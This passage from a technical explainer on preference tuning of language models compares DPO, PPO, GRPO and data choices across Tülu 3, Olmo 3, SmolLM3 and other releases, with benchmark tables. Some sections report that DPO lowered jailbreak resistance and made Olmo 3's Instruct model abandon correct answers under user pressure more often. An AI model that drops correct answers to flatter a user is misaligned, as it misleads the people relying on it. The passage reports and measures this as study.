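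Safety fell with all four datasets, most of all with the Qwen 3B pairs. Those pairs lowered resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the pairs favoured the model that was worse on this behaviour. That cannot fully explain the drop, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet training on the Llama pairs also lowered the score, to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets share, are partly responsible.

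### Olmo 3's pairs

The Allen Institute used delta learning for the preference stage of Olmo 3, but with a much stronger model on the chosen side. For the version that reasons at length before answering, it paired chosen reasoning and answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, on 200,000 prompts. The developers also had a practical reason to use delta learning, because a pipeline like Tülu 3's needs a varied pool of models and few open models at the time had visible reasoning.

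*Olmo 3* also reports that imitating a stronger model's answers no longer improved the model. The table shows its results for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint, and for that checkpoint after either further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers or DPO on the pairs.

| Test | SFT checkpoint | More SFT on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
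| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval English (reasoning) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
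| Average | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

More SFT on the preferred answers made the model worse, as it had in Zephyr's ablation. DPO's gains were largest in mathematics, code and logic, but scores fell by 4.5 points on IFEval and slightly on MMLU and BigBenchHard.

It is less clear why imitation failed here than in the Llama example, because Qwen3-32B was much stronger than the student, averaging 83.2 on these tests against 70.3. The developers conjecture that its answers were still worse than the SFT data the student had already seen, about 2.3 million examples that they had filtered heavily. If so, the result supports the idea that a model can still learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers when imitating the chosen ones no longer helps. The experiment did not test whether DPO could have done equally well with a weaker model writing the chosen answers.

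The version of Olmo 3 that answers directly gained even more from DPO. At 7 billion parameters, its MATH score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3, though LiveCodeBench fell from 20.0 to 18.8. At 32 billion, AIME 2025 rose from 8.2 to 23.3, while the safety average fell from 92.1 to 88.9. For these models, *Olmo 3* combines pairs made by the size rule with pairs ranked by a judge, and reports that the two kinds complement each other.

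Geng and Lambert add that the judged part of the preference data needed changes before DPO worked well. The team deliberately put weak models into the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Zephyr's developers had picked the rejected answer at random.

More preference training was not always better. The Olmo 3 developers trained for one epoch and tuned the number of pairs, because they found that stopping early was important for good results. This fits the logistic-regression proof, in which a student that trains too long learns its teachers' errors, and the SmolLM3 results, in which thinking-mode performance declined beyond 100,000 pairs.

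According to Geng and Lambert, an SFT checkpoint that scored below another could end up well ahead after both went through DPO. A team that chooses its SFT data by SFT scores alone may therefore discard the data that would have led to the better final model.

SmolLM3's developers had built almost the same pairs for their thinking mode, and their model also improved, although they trained it with APO-zero instead of length-normalised DPO. Two different losses worked with similar pairs, which is some evidence that the data mattered more than the loss. But the two projects used different base models, SFT checkpoints and tests, so their results can't show which loss worked better with those pairs.

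### When the gap teaches the wrong thing

Two models differ in style as well as quality, and DPO cannot tell which difference the developer cares about. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple formula for the problem. Take a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, that appears in a share p(chosen) of one model's answers and p(rejected) of the other's. A classifier that sees only this feature can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

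½ + ½ · |p(chosen) − p(rejected)|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time without any information about quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the new pairs have the same bias. With many models, answers from the one that uses bullet points most are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the shortcut becomes less useful.

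Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They then made new versions with the same prompts but answers from only two models each. All runs used length-normalised DPO, with a search over β and the learning rate. The original data raised the OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint's average on four tests by 4.8 points, while the two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on two-model data than on the original.

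The two-model runs ranked about 27% more of their training pairs correctly, as one would expect if the model were learning a shortcut, but the improvement did not carry over to the benchmarks. In the Qwen3 data, the chosen answer was the longer one in about 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. The pairs made with OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias, but formatting on mathematics problems still revealed which model had written an answer. A classifier given only features such as bold text and hash signs scored 83% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and 100% for another pair of models.

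Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always chose the answer from the higher tier. Compared with the average two-model dataset, this raised the gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B. It made no real difference for Mistral 7B, and all the results stayed well below those with the original judged data. A lack of variety therefore explains at most part of the shortfall. The experiment also does not prove that style caused the damage, because nobody trained on the same pairs with the stylistic differences removed.

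These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data with just two models. Length may explain some of the difference. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a model could not lower the loss on those pairs simply by writing more. The rejected answers were longer partly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Length does not explain why the OLMo 2 pairs also failed. The student may also matter, since Geng and colleagues' main students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were stronger than most of those that Curci and colleagues trained.

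The shortcut explanation is plausible because, in the heading experiment, a difference of one heading per answer was enough to ruin the model's style. Models can also learn unwanted behavior unrelated to formatting, such as sycophancy, from pairs like Olmo 3's.

### What reasoning models learn from the gap

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Decomposing the Delta* which differences between chosen and rejected answers matter for reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of worked solutions to 16,500 mathematics problems. The rejected solutions always came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, while the chosen ones came from models of increasing strength, up to Nemotron-49B.

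A wider gap hardly changed the mathematics scores, even though all the training problems were mathematical, but scores on science questions and code rose steadily. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much more. An AI judge rated stronger models' solutions higher in every respect it assessed. For example, when it scored out of 5 how well each step followed from the last, s1-7B beat s1-3B by 0.96 points and Nemotron-49B beat s1-3B by 2.08.

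Whether the final answers in the preference pairs were correct mattered surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues built pairs from a single model's solutions, those of Nemotron-4B, using all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The student started at 71.1% on mathematics, and every combination improved it, even preferring a wrong answer to a right one. The resulting scores ranged from 71.9% to 73.0%, with the conventional choice of a right answer over a wrong one doing best.

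Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. But a gain from pairs in which the incorrect answer is preferred to the correct one could also mean that part of the improvement doesn't depend on the labels, or that differences of a point are noise. A run with randomly assigned labels would help distinguish these explanations. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversing the pairs did remove the benefit. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell to 63.2 when the order was reversed.

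Selecting the pairs with the widest gaps also let Lee and colleagues train on less data. On the harder mathematics tests, 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. Step-by-step coherence was the most reliable basis for selection. The smaller set may have worked partly because little data is needed anyway, since SmolLM3's results were broadly stable from 2,000 pairs upwards.

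### Changing the data and the loss together

An appendix to Geng and colleagues' paper gives the most direct comparison of the effects of data and objective. They trained the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on their best pairs with both SimPO and DPO, and searched over SimPO's learning rate, β, margin and dataset size. SimPO averaged 62.4 and DPO 63.4, up from the checkpoint's 57.2. When they used DPO on each of the four datasets in the earlier table, the averages ranged from 59.3 to 63.4. Changing the pairs therefore moved the average by up to 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for changing the loss.

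Most of that one-point gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1. Averaged over the other ten tests, the two losses differ by only a third of a point. But Geng and colleagues ran SimPO on only one dataset, so we don't know whether the gap would have been larger on weaker pairs. The 4.1-point range also depends on which datasets they included.

Lee and colleagues tried both DPO and KTO in their experiment with increasingly strong models for the chosen responses, but dropped KTO because DPO consistently did better in early tests. Other studies held either the data or the objective fixed. *When Data is the Algorithm* compared datasets under length-normalised DPO, while the Apertus team compared losses on the same pairs in two large searches.

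The effects of the preference data and the objective probably don't add up independently. In Meng and colleagues' tests, normalising DPO by length helped on the original UltraFeedback pairs but hurt on pairs that Mistral 7B Instruct had written. The starting checkpoints also differed, but if the data caused even part of that reversal, no single number can describe how much the objective matters.

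Properly measuring how the loss and the dataset interact would mean training with every combination of several losses and datasets, and tuning each one. With two losses, three datasets and 16 settings for each combination, the number the Apertus team first tried for normalised DPO, that would take 96 training runs, not counting repeats with different random seeds.

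## Why keep an offline stage when reinforcement learning is available?

Developers kept DPO mainly because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. When the Allen Institute compared DPO with PPO on the same preference data, PPO scored about a point higher in one project and slightly lower in the next, where it also took 14 times as much computing time. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 therefore use DPO for broad preferences and reinforcement learning mostly for skills that a program can check. The case for running DPO before reinforcement learning has weakened since, and by 2026 several developers had moved the offline stage or dropped it.

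### What PPO needs that DPO does not

PPO starts from the same preference pairs as DPO but first uses them to train a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single score R for an answer. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), which is the DPO loss with scores in place of log-ratios. The main training then repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes new answers to a batch of prompts.
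2. The reward model scores each answer, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the reference model.
3. A value model estimates, at each token, how much reward to expect from that point on. If it expected 0.4 and the answer earned 1, the difference of 0.6 (the advantage) marks those tokens as better than expected.
4. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It limits each change, in Tülu 3 to about 20% of the token's earlier probability, and also updates the value model.

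Reinforcement learning with PPO requires four models, two of which are trained at the same time. DPO needs only the model in training and the reference model. Lambert and colleagues kept the reference model out of memory by computing its log-probabilities for all the pairs in advance. PPO can't do this because its answers are generated during training. Generating them is also slow, because a model generates one token at a time.

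PPO has the advantage of training on the model's current responses. DPO's pairs are collected beforehand, so they may include mistakes the model no longer makes and omit new ones it has picked up.

### PPO's small lead in 2024

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues first trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT checkpoint with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, which included human comparisons, votes from web forums and judgements by language models. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories, and averaged the category scores. The averages ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 for the SFT checkpoint.

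They then ran both methods on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to about 61,000 pairs. Each cell shows the DPO score, then the PPO score.

| Preference data | Average | Reasoning | Code | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 56.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 / 57.3 | 47.8 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 / 55.9 | 50.2 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 |
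| HH-RLHF | 57.8 / 57.9 | 47.6 / 48.6 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 / 58.7 | 45.8 / 51.2 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 / 62.2 | 50.9 / 52.0 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO in every comparison, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its largest lead in mathematics was 2.5 points. Changing the dataset mattered more, since DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the datasets in the table.

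PPO's gains over DPO were uneven. Its advantage in code came largely from DPO falling below the SFT checkpoint on three of the five datasets, which PPO never did. In safety, PPO led by an average of 2.3 points because DPO greatly lowered the safety score on the Chatbot Arena data, while on the other four datasets the two methods were within a point of each other. PPO was less truthful than DPO on four of the five datasets.

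Better reward models did little for the trained model's overall average. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one raised the trained model's GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the model trained with it got slightly worse, averaging 61.6. A developer therefore can't reliably choose a reward model without running PPO, so tuning the method takes a lot of compute.

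### Why Tülu 3 still used DPO

Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model. Five months later, many of the same researchers released Tülu 3, which used DPO for its preference stage.

Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO again late in development. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO data mixes and ran PPO on the same prompts, varying the penalty for diverging from the reference model and the learning-rate warm-up. PPO's best average scores were slightly below DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one.

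The team trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it, and it acknowledged that PPO might have come out ahead with more tuning or computing time. But one PPO run took as much computing as 14 DPO runs, each of which could test a different version of the data. Given how much the data had mattered in the earlier study, the DPO runs were probably a better use of a limited budget. Meta also cited DPO's lower computing requirements as a reason for using it in Llama 3.

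### Preferences first, then checkable skills

Lambert and colleagues kept PPO for RLVR. A correct answer earned 10 points, and an answer that never ended lost 10. Half of the prompts came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions with checkable constraints.

The preference data was still useful in this stage. PPO worked best when the value model started as a copy of a reward model trained on that data, but adding the reward model's scores to the result of the program's check made training results noisier.

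The table gives Tülu 3's scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The tests for the largest model used somewhat different settings, and its average covers ten tests instead of twelve.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
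| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

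DPO accounted for almost all of the improvement over SFT at the two smaller sizes. RLVR added 0.4 points to the average at 8 billion parameters and nothing at 70 billion. But at 405 billion parameters, nearly all of the 2.1-point gain from DPO came from AlpacaEval 2, and the MATH score fell by 3.5 points. RLVR then raised MATH by 7.4 points.

RLVR had only a small effect on the 8-billion-parameter model's average score, partly because the team picked a more balanced checkpoint. Some runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model changed little from its DPO starting point, perhaps because the learning rate was low.

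### Reinforcement learning does more in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 developers replaced PPO with a modified version of GRPO, which needs no value model. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

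With GRPO and a checking program, generation is the main remaining use of compute, and a large one for a model that reasons at length. In a typical Olmo 3 run, each training step took about 1,000 seconds, but updating the model took only 125 of them. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, while reinforcement learning for the first version took about five days. The team then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think.

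Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. "Think" models reason at length before answering, and "Instruct" models answer directly. In the 32-billion-parameter Think column, the last score in each cell is for Olmo 3.1.

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
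| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.3 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 → 60.6 → 66.5 | 70.5 → 74.5 → 80.1 | 18.0 → 28.4 → 32.9 | 30.6 → 51.1 → 61.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 86.4 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
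| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 83.6 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

Reinforcement learning contributed far more here than in Tülu 3. It raised the larger Instruct model's AIME 2025 score by 34.6 points, more than twice the gain from DPO. It also reversed the drops in IFEval scores that DPO had caused in both Think models. DPO still produced nearly all of the smaller Think model's gain in code and most of its gain on AIME 2025.

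Chat scores, by contrast, fell during reinforcement learning. Both 32-billion-parameter models scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO and then lost about ten points, which took the Think model back to its SFT score. They fell even though the reinforcement learning data included ordinary chat prompts, with a language model grading the answers. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning now overlap in what they train, but reinforcement learning can still undo some of the gains from preference tuning.

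### Starting from SFT or from DPO

Scores from each stage can't show whether DPO was necessary, because reinforcement learning might have produced the same gains without it. Lambert and colleagues compared RLVR runs on GSM8K that started from SFT and DPO checkpoints. The run from SFT eventually matched the other's reward on the training problems, but the model moved further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually led to better test scores.

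*Olmo 3* has a broader comparison, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model from either checkpoint.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | BigBenchHard | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 83.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
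| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 86.8 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

The full sequence did best, scoring 2.2 points higher than reinforcement learning without DPO. DPO alone also beat reinforcement learning alone, with much less compute. Each result comes from a single run, and a third of the 2.2-point lead comes from GPQA, the test whose scores varied most when the developers repeated their evaluations. But the full sequence led reinforcement learning without DPO on eight of the ten tests and was at most half a point behind on the other two, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

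The comparison doesn't show that the advantage would last. Olmo 3.1 Think was still improving when the team stopped training after 2,300 steps, so a longer run from the SFT checkpoint might have caught up. Some of the DPO model's advantage may also come from Qwen3-32B's answers in its preference pairs rather than from the preference stage itself.

One result suggests that DPO gave reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reinforce. The developers sampled up to 32 answers to each AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. Even with 32 attempts, the DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model. This matters because GRPO can only reinforce a correct solution if the model sometimes finds one.

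### The best checkpoint may not have the best score

A model's score after one training stage is a poor guide to how well it will do after the next. Geng and Lambert saw a weaker SFT checkpoint overtake a stronger one after DPO, and a similar reversal occurred in Olmo 3's Instruct models after reinforcement learning. Limiting the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers made the DPO model more concise but lowered its scores, especially in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, however, the concise model was better. Training from the wordier checkpoint also showed signs of instability earlier. The developers suspect that conciseness helped the 7-billion-parameter model because reinforcement learning capped its answers at about 8,000 tokens, and a model that used fewer tokens per step could fit more reasoning under the cap.

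Most published comparisons of losses end with the preference stage, so their rankings may not hold for a full pipeline. A team that plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore compare its candidate DPO losses after that final stage.

### Can offline training hold a model back?

In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, Meta wrote that SFT and DPO could over-constrain a model and limit its exploration during online reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, code and mathematics. It switched to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage to fix remaining problems with answer quality. Meta published no comparison of the old and new orders.

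The concern is plausible, since a model that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves reinforcement learning few different answers to compare. In Olmo 3, DPO did make the model's output less varied, but the model still found correct solutions to more AIME problems, so the loss of variety did not stop it from exploring usefully. Meta used larger models and different data, and it cut back SFT as well as DPO, so both teams may have been right about their own models.

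After releasing SmolLM3, Hugging Face applied GRPO to the mode that answers without extended thinking, using mathematics problems with verified answers. The reward rose because the model began writing long chains of reasoning, in which it often wrote "Wait" and reconsidered its answer, although this mode was meant to avoid such reasoning. Before this training, a typical answer to an AIME 2025 problem was about 2,000 tokens long in this mode, compared with 16,000 in the thinking mode.

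The team then added a penalty for long answers, which is zero up to a chosen length and then grows steadily over a buffer to −1 at the maximum. For example, with a maximum of 3,000 tokens and a buffer of 500, an answer of 2,750 tokens loses half a point. Maximum lengths of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens gave the best balance, and GRPO then nearly doubled APO's AIME 2025 score.

The released SmolLM3 solved 9.3% of these problems without extended thinking, so doubling a score near that level means about three more correct answers out of 30. GRPO trained only on mathematics problems, the subject of the test. It probably started from the APO model, in which case the result shows that reinforcement learning adds something after an offline stage, not that it can replace one. Training both modes together remained unstable.

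### Fresh answers without full reinforcement learning

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning may come from learning from answers the model writes during training, which DPO can also do. The Apertus team used online DPO for this reason. Hugging Face reproduces results from experiments at FAIR, a Meta research lab, that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the model wrote new answers for DPO.

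| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, answering model updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, answering model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, answering model updated every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved scores about half as much as GRPO on each test. Updating the answer-generating model every 100 steps was enough for DPO to match GRPO, and more frequent updates brought no clear improvement. A developer without the equipment for continuous generation could therefore alternate between generating a large batch of answers and training on it. All the tests were in mathematics, so the results may not hold for chat.

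Alibaba used DPO in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, but the Qwen3 pipeline has no offline preference stage. According to Hugging Face, the largest Qwen3 models first learn from examples of long reasoning and then go through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They are then trained to combine the thinking and direct modes, and go through more general reinforcement learning after that.

The smaller Qwen3 models learn from the larger ones instead. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes an answer and the large one grades it token by token. In Qwen's tests, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 42.8 to 65.5 in 1,800 GPU hours, whereas reinforcement learning reached 55.5 in 17,920. For a small model with a strong teacher, distillation may therefore be a stronger alternative to DPO than reinforcement learning is. But it needs a suitable teacher, and the standard version requires both models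 to use the same tokenizer. Qwen3 shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need DPO, but without a matching run that included DPO, we can't tell whether the stage would have helped.

### What open releases did in 2026

When Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, most developers of open reasoning models were skipping preference tuning, though *Olmo 3* names SmolLM3 as an exception. Of the 2026 releases with published recipes, some included preference tuning and others did not.

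| Release | Offline preference stage |
|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 | Kept, with standard DPO |
| Limite 1B | Kept, with length-normalised DPO |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Kept, with DPO and an added classification loss |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Moved to after reinforcement learning, followed by online DPO |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Replaced by online DPO after reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Dropped in favour of RLVR and RLHF |
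| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Dropped in favour of RLVR and feedback from teacher models |

The list covers only four development teams, and three of its rows are NVIDIA's, so it doesn't show how common each choice was. But a developer's choice can differ from one model to the next, as NVIDIA's did.

DPO usually prepares a model for reinforcement learning, but it can also come afterward and repair some of the problems that reinforcement learning leaves. Apertus's developers used offline DPO to lengthen their larger model's answers, which reinforcement learning had made too short. Meta also used a light DPO stage for repair after reinforcement learning on Llama 4.

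## Do the gains carry over to tests and behaviours nobody tuned for?

On tests the developers had set aside, Tülu 3 kept much of its average gain from DPO but almost none of its gain in mathematics. In a comparison of fifteen losses, doing well in chat only roughly predicted doing well elsewhere, and the same loss could help one model and harm another. Behaviour that nobody had measured during development also changed. After DPO, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model gave up correct answers under user pressure more than twice as often as before. Tülu 2's decline in languages other than English, SmolLM3's decline on long inputs and the errors in Yuan's classification task were similar surprises.

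### Tülu 3's paired tests

For each of five skills, Lambert and colleagues compared scores on a development test with scores on an unseen test they had kept aside. The unseen tests also word their prompts differently, so a gain had to carry over to new wording as well as new questions. On MATH, a development test, the model sees four worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. On DeepMind Mathematics, its unseen counterpart, the model gets a description of the task and answer format, which is closer to what a user might write. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

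| Development test / unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU / GPQA (knowledge) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 31.9 → 31.2 → 35.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 43.3 → 48.0 → 48.0 |
| BigBenchHard / AGIEval (reasoning) | 67.9 → 65.8 → 66.0 | 56.2 → 61.8 → 59.3 | 82.7 → 81.8 → 82.0 | 73.2 → 75.0 → 75.0 |
| MATH / DeepMind Mathematics | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 32.3 → 33.0 → 35.4 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 49.7 → 49.4 → 49.8 |
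| HumanEval / BigCodeBench (code) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 9.5 → 7.4 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 12.2 → 23.0 → 21.6 |
| IFEval / IFEval-OOD (exact instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 17.6 → 23.9 → 24.3 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 26.8 → 26.4 → 27.8 |
| Average | 64.9 → 68.3 → 68.8 | 29.9 → 31.9 → 32.4 | 78.1 → 80.5 → 80.7 | 41.0 → 44.4 → 44.4 |

DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.4 points on the development tests and 2.0 points on the unseen tests. The 70-billion-parameter model gained more on the unseen tests than on the development tests, but about two-thirds of its unseen gain came from BigCodeBench, where it solved roughly 16 more of 148 problems. The smaller model solved about three fewer BigCodeBench problems after DPO and another three fewer after RLVR. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages improved coding on the harder unseen test, but this is true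 only of the larger model.

The mathematics gain largely disappeared on the unseen test. DPO raised MATH scores by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger, but on DeepMind Mathematics the smaller model gained only 0.7 points and the larger lost 0.3. Lambert and colleagues conclude that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent, mainly to its format. MATH often asks for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas. The trained models also wrote LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their reasoning and often caused the program that extracts the final answer to fail. Some of the missing gain may therefore be real ability that the scores don't reflect. This evidence suggests that the training data and the choice of development test contributed to the gap, although the unseen results cover only one preference loss.

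Gains in exact instruction following carried over better. DPO raised the smaller model's score by 8.3 points on IFEval and by 6.3 on IFEval-OOD, which tests different constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. When Lambert and colleagues removed the synthetic "persona" data from the SFT mix, IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6 but IFEval-OOD stayed at about 18. So the model had learned IFEval's own constraints from that data, and something more general from DPO. The larger model's scores hardly changed on either test.

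Lambert and colleagues also see the gap between the two scores, 82.4 and 24.3 for the finished 8-billion-parameter model, as a sign that models in general overfit to IFEval. That is likely, but some of the new constraints are also harder, such as one that requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

On the two reasoning tests, DPO lowered scores on BigBenchHard but raised them on AGIEval at both model sizes, so a team that looked only at BigBenchHard would have concluded that preference tuning harms reasoning. Apertus's results were more reassuring, because its held-out tests ranked the training methods in the same order as the development suite.

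### Ahead on familiar tests, behind on new ones

Tülu 3 compares less favourably with Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base model. The unseen average in this comparison covers seven tests.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development average | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| Unseen average | 34.2 | 36.4 | 47.2 | 51.3 |
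| AlpacaEval 2 (development, chat) | 34.5 | 24.2 | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| HREF (unseen, general instructions) | 32.7 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 45.6 |

Tülu 3 led on the development tests but trailed on the unseen ones at both sizes. Lambert and colleagues call the unseen results comparable and conclude that the recipe generalises well. "Comparable" is a fair description of the scores, but Lambert and colleagues don't address the change from leading to trailing. One possible explanation, which they could not rule out, is that Meta used some of the unseen tests to develop its own models.

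HREF has professionally written prompts in 11 categories, and for most of them the judge also sees a human-written answer. The judge agreed with people 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the different mix of tasks may explain Tülu 3's weaker results. The choice of judge may also have affected the scores, because the judge is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, one of the models in the comparison. The scores reflect entire pipelines, so they cast doubt on the development suite as a guide but provide little evidence about DPO in particular.

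### Easier to trick

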